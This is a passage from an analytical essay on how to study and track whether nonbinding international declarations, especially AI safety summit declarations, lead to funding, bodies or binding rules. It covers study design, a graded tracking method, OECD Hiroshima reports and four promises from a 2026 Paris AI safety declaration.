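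### Distortions that a larger table would still have

Six of the 24 texts are less than three years old. Statisticians call such cases censored, because observation ends before the outcome has had a fair chance to occur. The "No" for New Delhi is therefore much more likely to change than the "No" for the 2005 cloning declaration.

Follow-up can take a very long time. Benveniste and colleagues recount that governments adopted a UN plan of action against desertification in 1977 but signed a treaty only in 1994. A coder would have recorded a failure after ten years and a signed treaty after twenty, though the treaty seems to have changed little.

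Comparing texts at the same age removes most of the apparent difference in funded bodies. Nine risk-framed and five innovation-framed texts are at least three years old. Two of the nine (22%) and one of the five (20%) led to a funded body within their first three years. Age is a bigger problem when comparing AI texts because their age and framing are correlated.

The table also over-represents famous texts. People still write about Asilomar partly because the US National Institutes of Health acted on what the scientists wanted, and a similar statement that everyone ignored would be hard to find. The table includes two AI declarations from before 2020, while the Arizona State University database contains 634 AI texts from that period. Even a study of every nonbinding text would have some selection bias. Benveniste and colleagues suggest that governments go straight to binding targets where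 they agree strongly, so they may never have needed declarations for the dangers they took most seriously.

Some rows are not independent because they share a host or an occasion. Two came from the Seoul summit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources traces the international network of safety institutes to a separate statement of intent released there. The Global Methane Pledge and the Breakthrough Agenda both came from the 2021 Glasgow conference, and UNESCO adopted two of the three rights-framed texts. If a host is unusually energetic, all of its texts may do well regardless of framing.

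Framing also tends to vary with other features of the text. The New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the summit created no means of enforcement. If nothing follows the declaration, the cause could be the hopeful framing or the lack of firm promises. Of the six texts in the table with a dated promise, three led to a body or a binding rule, compared with five of the other 18.

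More precise texts may have more modest aims. Benveniste and colleagues rated 43% of the treaty goals that came with binding technical targets as highly specific and 21% as highly ambitious. For goals without such targets, the figures were 17% and 52%. A precise text may therefore have a better record because its goals are less ambitious.

The most difficult distortion is that governments choose framings that suit their plans. Treaty scholars have debated the same problem over an International Monetary Fund rule that bars members who accept it from restricting current-account payments. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the rule made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) asked whether governments complied because of the commitment or because of whatever led them to accept it. Her model,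 which tried to account for unobserved reasons for accepting the rule, reduced the estimate to 13 points.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the difference came from how the two models handled the time since a country's last restriction. Correcting for selection alone lowered the estimate by only about four points. They also compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and found an effect close to the original. They argued that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and make them try harder. The same could be true of framing, so evidence that governments already had plans would not prove that the wording had no effect.

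### A better study

A better study would list all declarations from a fixed period and include every one, or a random sample. Choosing 1990 to 2016 would give each text ten years to produce results. AI declarations would need a separate sample with a shorter window, such as three years. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) used a random sample from the UN Treaty Series, but nonbinding texts have no equivalent register, so researchers would have to combine UN resolutions, summit archives and existing databases.

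They could get a larger sample by studying individual promises. *G7 France*, a guide to the 2026 Évian summit, counts 332 G7 commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum technology. Promises from the same summit tend to succeed or fail together, however, so they provide less information than the same number of separate texts. A common correction is:

effective sample = total / (1 + (promises per summit − 1) × correlation)

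If the 332 promises came evenly from 15 summits and the correlation within each were 0.1, they would be worth about 107 independent ones.

Next, two readers would classify the preambles with names and dates removed, and measure how often they agreed. Other people would record the outcomes without seeing the preambles.

The researchers would then match each risk-framed text with an innovation-framed one on a similar topic, with similar signatories and precision, and leave out texts without a match. Even the closest pair in the table, the Global Methane Pledge and the Breakthrough Agenda, is imperfect, because only the pledge has a numerical target. A strict study might find very few pairs.

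The mix of signatories matters too. Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024) describe an argument that countries with civil law systems prefer binding obligations and countries with common law systems prefer nonbinding ones. Matching declarations on precision could hide some of the effect of framing. If drafters who are worried about a danger also write firmer promises, precision is part of how framing works. The researchers should report results with and without this matching.

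Survival analysis would deal with censoring, because it studies how long something takes to happen and keeps recent cases in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed them. Fredriksson and colleagues used it to study when 175 countries ratified the Paris Agreement. The 11 risk-framed texts provide a small example. Two led to a binding rule in year two, so 9/11, or 82%, had not. The Seoul and Bletchley declarations then drop out because they are less than four years old, which leaves seven texts at year four. One of those led to a rule, so 6/7, or 86%, did not. Multiplying 82% by 86% gives 70%, so the estimated chance of a binding rule within four years is 30%, compared with 27% from the simple count of 3/11.

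A full analysis would compare how quickly outcomes follow in the two groups and account for texts that never lead to an outcome, much as *Delayed Ratification* (2011) examines why governments sign some treaties and never ratify them. Survival analysis works only if recent texts resemble older ones apart from their age. AI summit declarations probably don't meet that condition, because their framing has changed over time.

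Finally, the researchers would publish their plan before collecting any outcomes. In it, they would define each threshold and explain how they would treat collective targets, undated promises and laws with several causes. They would also name one main outcome, because testing three independent outcomes at the 5% level would give a 14% chance of at least one false positive even if framing had no effect.

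### What result would count against each hypothesis

If warnings lead to action, monitoring bodies and binding rules should follow risk-framed texts more often, or sooner, than matched innovation-framed ones. Equal rates would count against this hypothesis if the study were large and precise enough to rule out a meaningful gap, perhaps 15 percentage points. A nonsignificant result from 24 texts would not be enough.

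The opportunity hypothesis predicts that more public funding will follow innovation-framed declarations. It would be less plausible if budgets grew no faster after these declarations than after risk-framed ones, accounting for growth before signing.

If a gap between the two framings remained after researchers accounted for what governments had already planned, the common-cause explanation would be hard to defend. If the gap disappeared, both hypotheses about framing would lose most of their support.

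## How can follow-through be tracked?

A study like that needs a record of what signatories did after each declaration, and for the AI summits nobody keeps one. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, point out that the series has no framework for following deliverables from one summit to the next. But anyone with a spreadsheet and some patience can track a single declaration in six steps:

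1. Split the text into single promises.
2. For each promise, write down who must act, what they must do, by when, and what evidence would settle the matter.
3. Record what already existed before the signing date.
4. Check again at set intervals.
5. Grade how far each signatory has got.
6. Ask separately whether the declaration made a difference.

Governments and AI companies signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron, and it makes a good test. The Government of the Netherlands' copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration is separate from the February 2025 summit statement and the 2018 Paris Call on cyberspace. On the word list used for the summit declarations, it scores +1.36, slightly above Bletchley, and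 its preamble alone scores +0.62, so it is risk-framed.

### Splitting the text into promises

The Global Governance Program's manual for scoring G7 and G20 promises has rules for counting them that also work for other declarations. Two actions joined by "and" usually count as separate promises, unless they are very similar. Actions joined by "or" count as one promise, because doing either is enough. Items listed after "including" are normally examples, not extra promises.

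In the Paris text, signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "while also creating a publicly accessible shared repository". This counts as two promises, since they could publish the findings without building the repository. Several other passages contain no promise. For example, signatories "recognize the value" of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help, which leaves them free to do nothing. Counted this way, the declaration contains about 11 promises.

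The deadline and funding fields are empty for all 11 promises. It is also sometimes unclear who is supposed to act. Some promises apply to "developers of frontier models", but the text doesn't define the term. Among the nine companies, Hugging Face mainly runs a platform for sharing models and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so either could reasonably say that these promises don't apply to it.

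Each signatory needs its own row for each promise. If nine governments promise whistleblower channels, a single row marked "partly done" would not show which of them had acted.

### Fixing the baseline

The text of a declaration can change, so anyone tracking follow-through should save a dated copy of each version and state which one they use as the baseline. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and says the statement is still open to endorsements. The Dutch copy from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the civil society organisations and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Canada's copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and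 security* (2026) add "verification".

The next step is to record what signatories were already doing. Governments often time announcements for the signing, as Britain did before Bletchley and Mission Innovation, so a record made only the day before would count those announcements as existing policy. A record from a year earlier would avoid most of this problem, and a second from the day before would show what changed during negotiations. For budgets, several earlier years are better, because spending that was already growing by 10% a year would probably have kept growing.

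### Grading progress

A simple scale has five grades:

| Grade | Stage | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No action | A thorough search that found nothing |
| 1 | Announcement | A signatory has said publicly what it will do, beyond repeating the declaration |
| 2 | Budget | An approved budget or published accounts show money for the task |
| 3 | Operation | Staff are at work, or outsiders can use or read the result |
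| 4 | Rule in force | A law, regulation or treaty now requires the conduct |

Follow-through is the change in grade since the baseline. A government that had a working institute before it signed starts at grade 3, and if it is still at grade 3 two years later, its change is zero.

The grades are only roughly in order. For example, the Southeast Asian haze treaty was in force long before its coordinating centre opened, and a research fund may never need a law. Recording the date of each stage is therefore better than averaging the grades, which would treat half a law as equal to a budget.

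Two extra marks are useful. "Unknown" covers cases where the evidence would probably not be public even if the signatory had acted, as with many US federal AI requirements. "Reversed" covers rules and bodies that governments later dropped, such as the 2024 US memo that let people opt out of government AI.

Checks at six months, one year, three years and ten years would suit most declarations, and any deadline in the text gets its own check. Setting the dates in advance prevents critics and supporters from choosing a moment that favors their view.

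### Where to find evidence, and common errors

| Source | What it can settle | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | Whether a government approved and spent the money | Planned and actual spending often differ, so compare the budget with year-end accounts |
| Staffing reports | Whether a body has its own people | Staff on loan may return to their old jobs |
| Treaty depositaries, which keep a treaty's official copy | Who has signed and ratified, and when the treaty takes effect | Signing is not ratifying |
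| Legislative databases | Whether a bill became law and when each part applies | Later amendments, such as the delay to the EU's AI Act |
| Company filings with securities regulators | Spending and risks that matter to investors | Many private companies don't file, and safety practices rarely appear |

Company filings have one advantage over blog posts, which is that a false statement to investors can have legal consequences.

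The most common error is to count announced money as committed. The $200 billion in Fortune's headline about the New Delhi summit belongs at grade 1 until budgets or accounts show that someone has committed it.

Institutions can also overstate their follow-through by counting old money again. After the 2009 G8 summit in L'Aquila, Italy, donors pledged about $22 billion for farming and food security in poor countries, but less than a third of it was new. Trackers can catch this by checking which budget line the money came from and whether that line existed at the baseline.

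Dead links cause the opposite error, undercounting follow-through. The White House website is replaced when a new president takes office, and the National Archives keeps the old one at a different address. Links to the 2023 company commitments therefore stopped working in January 2025, although the documents still existed. A missing page should count as "unknown" until someone has searched the archives.

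Self-reporting is a harder problem because many promises have no other source of evidence. A tracker should at least show readers whether the evidence came from the signatory, from an official document such as audited accounts, or from an outsider who checked. A grade of 3 based only on a company's blog post is weaker than one based on an inspector's visit.

### What the Hiroshima reports show

The largest source of company answers on AI safety is a public questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025 at the G7's request. It is based on a voluntary code of conduct that lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The code came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023.

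The first version of the OECD's questionnaire had 39 questions, according to Brookings. They covered seven themes, which the OECD kept when it simplified the questionnaire in May 2026. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists these as risk identification; risk management and information security; transparency; governance and incidents; labelling of AI-made content; research and investment; and wider human interests. Organisations have to explain, for example, how they classify risks, test systems and protect data quality, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025).

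By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. The newer questionnaire combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count practices as well as read about them. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Of those 26, 20 described specific ways of identifying the risks.

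But these are counts of what organisations wrote. The OECD publishes each report in full without checking whether it is true. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff would confirm only that the organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links. Organisations with poor practices also have the least reason to report.

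The list can be used to compare pledges with the reports submitted. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had committed to taking part, with reports due by 15 April 2025. The OECD had published reports from 12 of them by 23 April, and it published Amazon's in October. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Only about 20 of them had a report on the list by the end of November.

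The deadline may explain the difference. In 2026 organisations could report at any time, and the OECD only encouraged them to do so by 1 September. It has since set 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for its next analysis. But the two groups also differ in makeup. The 2025 companies were mostly large and well known, while many of the 2026 ones are small French firms. The other 35 have not broken a promise yet, because they never gave a date.

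### Policy databases, summit trackers and forests

Digital Policy Alert, a global database of digital policy changes, is better for dates. Each entry gives a policy area, the type of instrument, the part of government responsible and a timeline. The timeline for a May 2026 G7 text, in Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026), lists only the adoption. Such entries are enough to list and date declarations, but they don't show whether anyone funded or carried out what the ministers agreed. If a timeline lists nothing after adoption, that may mean either that nothing happened or that no formal policy step followed.

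Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* includes a plan to track summit commitments that could fill this gap, but the plan has no date, so its deadline field would be empty, like those in the Paris text. In July the organisation announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes as a public tracker where organisations share their own actions. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field lacked "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The hub won't provide that verification unless someone checks the entries, and few organisations will post what they failed to do.

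Tracking is more mature in forest policy. Signatories of the 2014 New York Declaration on Forests set out to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. In Glasgow in 2021, more than 140 countries also promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. A coalition of research and campaign groups tracks progress on both pledges in an annual report, the Forest Declaration Assessment.

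The researchers take average deforestation in 2018–2020, about 8.3 million hectares a year, as the baseline and draw a straight line from there to zero in 2030. On that line, deforestation in 2024 would have been about 5.0 million hectares. The actual loss was about 8.1 million, 63% higher. The measurements come largely from satellites, so the tracking doesn't depend on governments reporting their own failures.

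Satellite images can track deforestation, but AI has no equivalent. Deforestation is also an effect, while most AI promises so far concern outputs such as offices and documents. Even the forest assessment can't show whether the declarations made a difference. Brazil signed the Glasgow declaration in 2021, and its loss of primary forest fell by more than a third in 2023, but the obvious explanation is that a new president had since taken office and restored enforcement.

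| Tool | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | Companies' own answers about how they manage risk | Whether the answers are true, and companies that don't report |
| Digital Policy Alert | Type of policy, responsible body and dates of formal steps | Money, staff and results |
| Partnership on AI | Actions that organisations choose to share, with a record of summit promises planned | Failures, unless someone checks independently |
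| Forest Declaration Assessment | Forest loss each year against a fixed path to the target | Whether the declarations caused any change |

No tool for tracking AI declarations covers all six steps. A researcher could take the dates from Digital Policy Alert and the companies' answers from the Hiroshima reports, but would have to find information on budgets and outside checks elsewhere.

### Four promises from the Paris Declaration

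The table sets out four of the Paris promises.

| Promise | Indicator | Evidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | A new document that several signatories use in their own tests | The document, and test reports that cite it | Companies' own safety frameworks, and the testing guidance from the international network of institutes |
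| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format | Share of signatories' new models with findings in that format | Company and government test reports | Reports that companies already publish in their own formats |
| Implement mechanisms to shut down models, including in training and internal use | A successful shutdown test that an outsider observed | A report by an independent evaluator | Halting conditions in existing company frameworks |
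| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | A named office that accepts reports about AI risks, with legal protection against retaliation | Statutes, the office's website and its yearly number of reports | Existing whistleblower laws |

The whistleblower promise is the easiest to check, because an office either accepts such reports or doesn't. Whether people can use it without fear is harder to establish, and the yearly number of reports is only a rough guide. Finland, France and the Netherlands already had to provide protected channels under a 2019 EU directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so they would start at grade 4 for those breaches. A new channel for dangers that the act doesn't cover would be progress, but citing the existing one would not.

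An outsider could confirm that a common framework exists but could never show that the signatories had broken the promise, because they can always say they are still working on it. A tracker can set its own deadline, such as three years after signing, as long as it makes clear that the signatories never agreed to it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text lacks teeth, and noted that it has no shared limits on risk. Even a framework without such limits would therefore satisfy the wording.

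Outsiders can only partly check whether companies keep the promise to publish. They can see what a company publishes and whether two companies use the same format, but not what a company holds back. Each company also decides which findings are sensitive, so one that published a single harmless result a year could claim to have kept its word. The separate promise of a shared repository is easier to check, since outsiders can look for a website.

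Outsiders can't check the shutdown promise as written, because the mechanisms are inside the companies and the text doesn't require a test, a report or a visit. Its examples are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", and under the manual's rule for "or", a restriction alone might be enough. The promise also covers only operations within the developers' control, which excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A better version would commit each developer to testing its shutdown mechanism by November 2027 in front of an independent evaluator, who would publish the result.

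The Hiroshima reports already provide a baseline for four of the nine companies. The OECD published new reports from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI on 2 October 2026, five weeks before the signing. Mistral pledged in May to report but had not done so by the end of November. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia had no reports on the OECD's list either, so a tracker would need to save their published policies now.

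The regular checks would fall in May and November 2027, then in 2029 and 2036. To judge whether the declaration made a difference, a tracker could compare the signatories with Google and Meta, which did not sign. If those two companies publish as many findings, in a form that is as easy to compare, the declaration probably changed little. If the signatories do better on these measures, the declaration may have helped, but companies that were already more willing to publish may also have been more willing to sign. The earlier Hiroshima reports would help separate these explanations, because Google filed them too and they show how open each company was before November.
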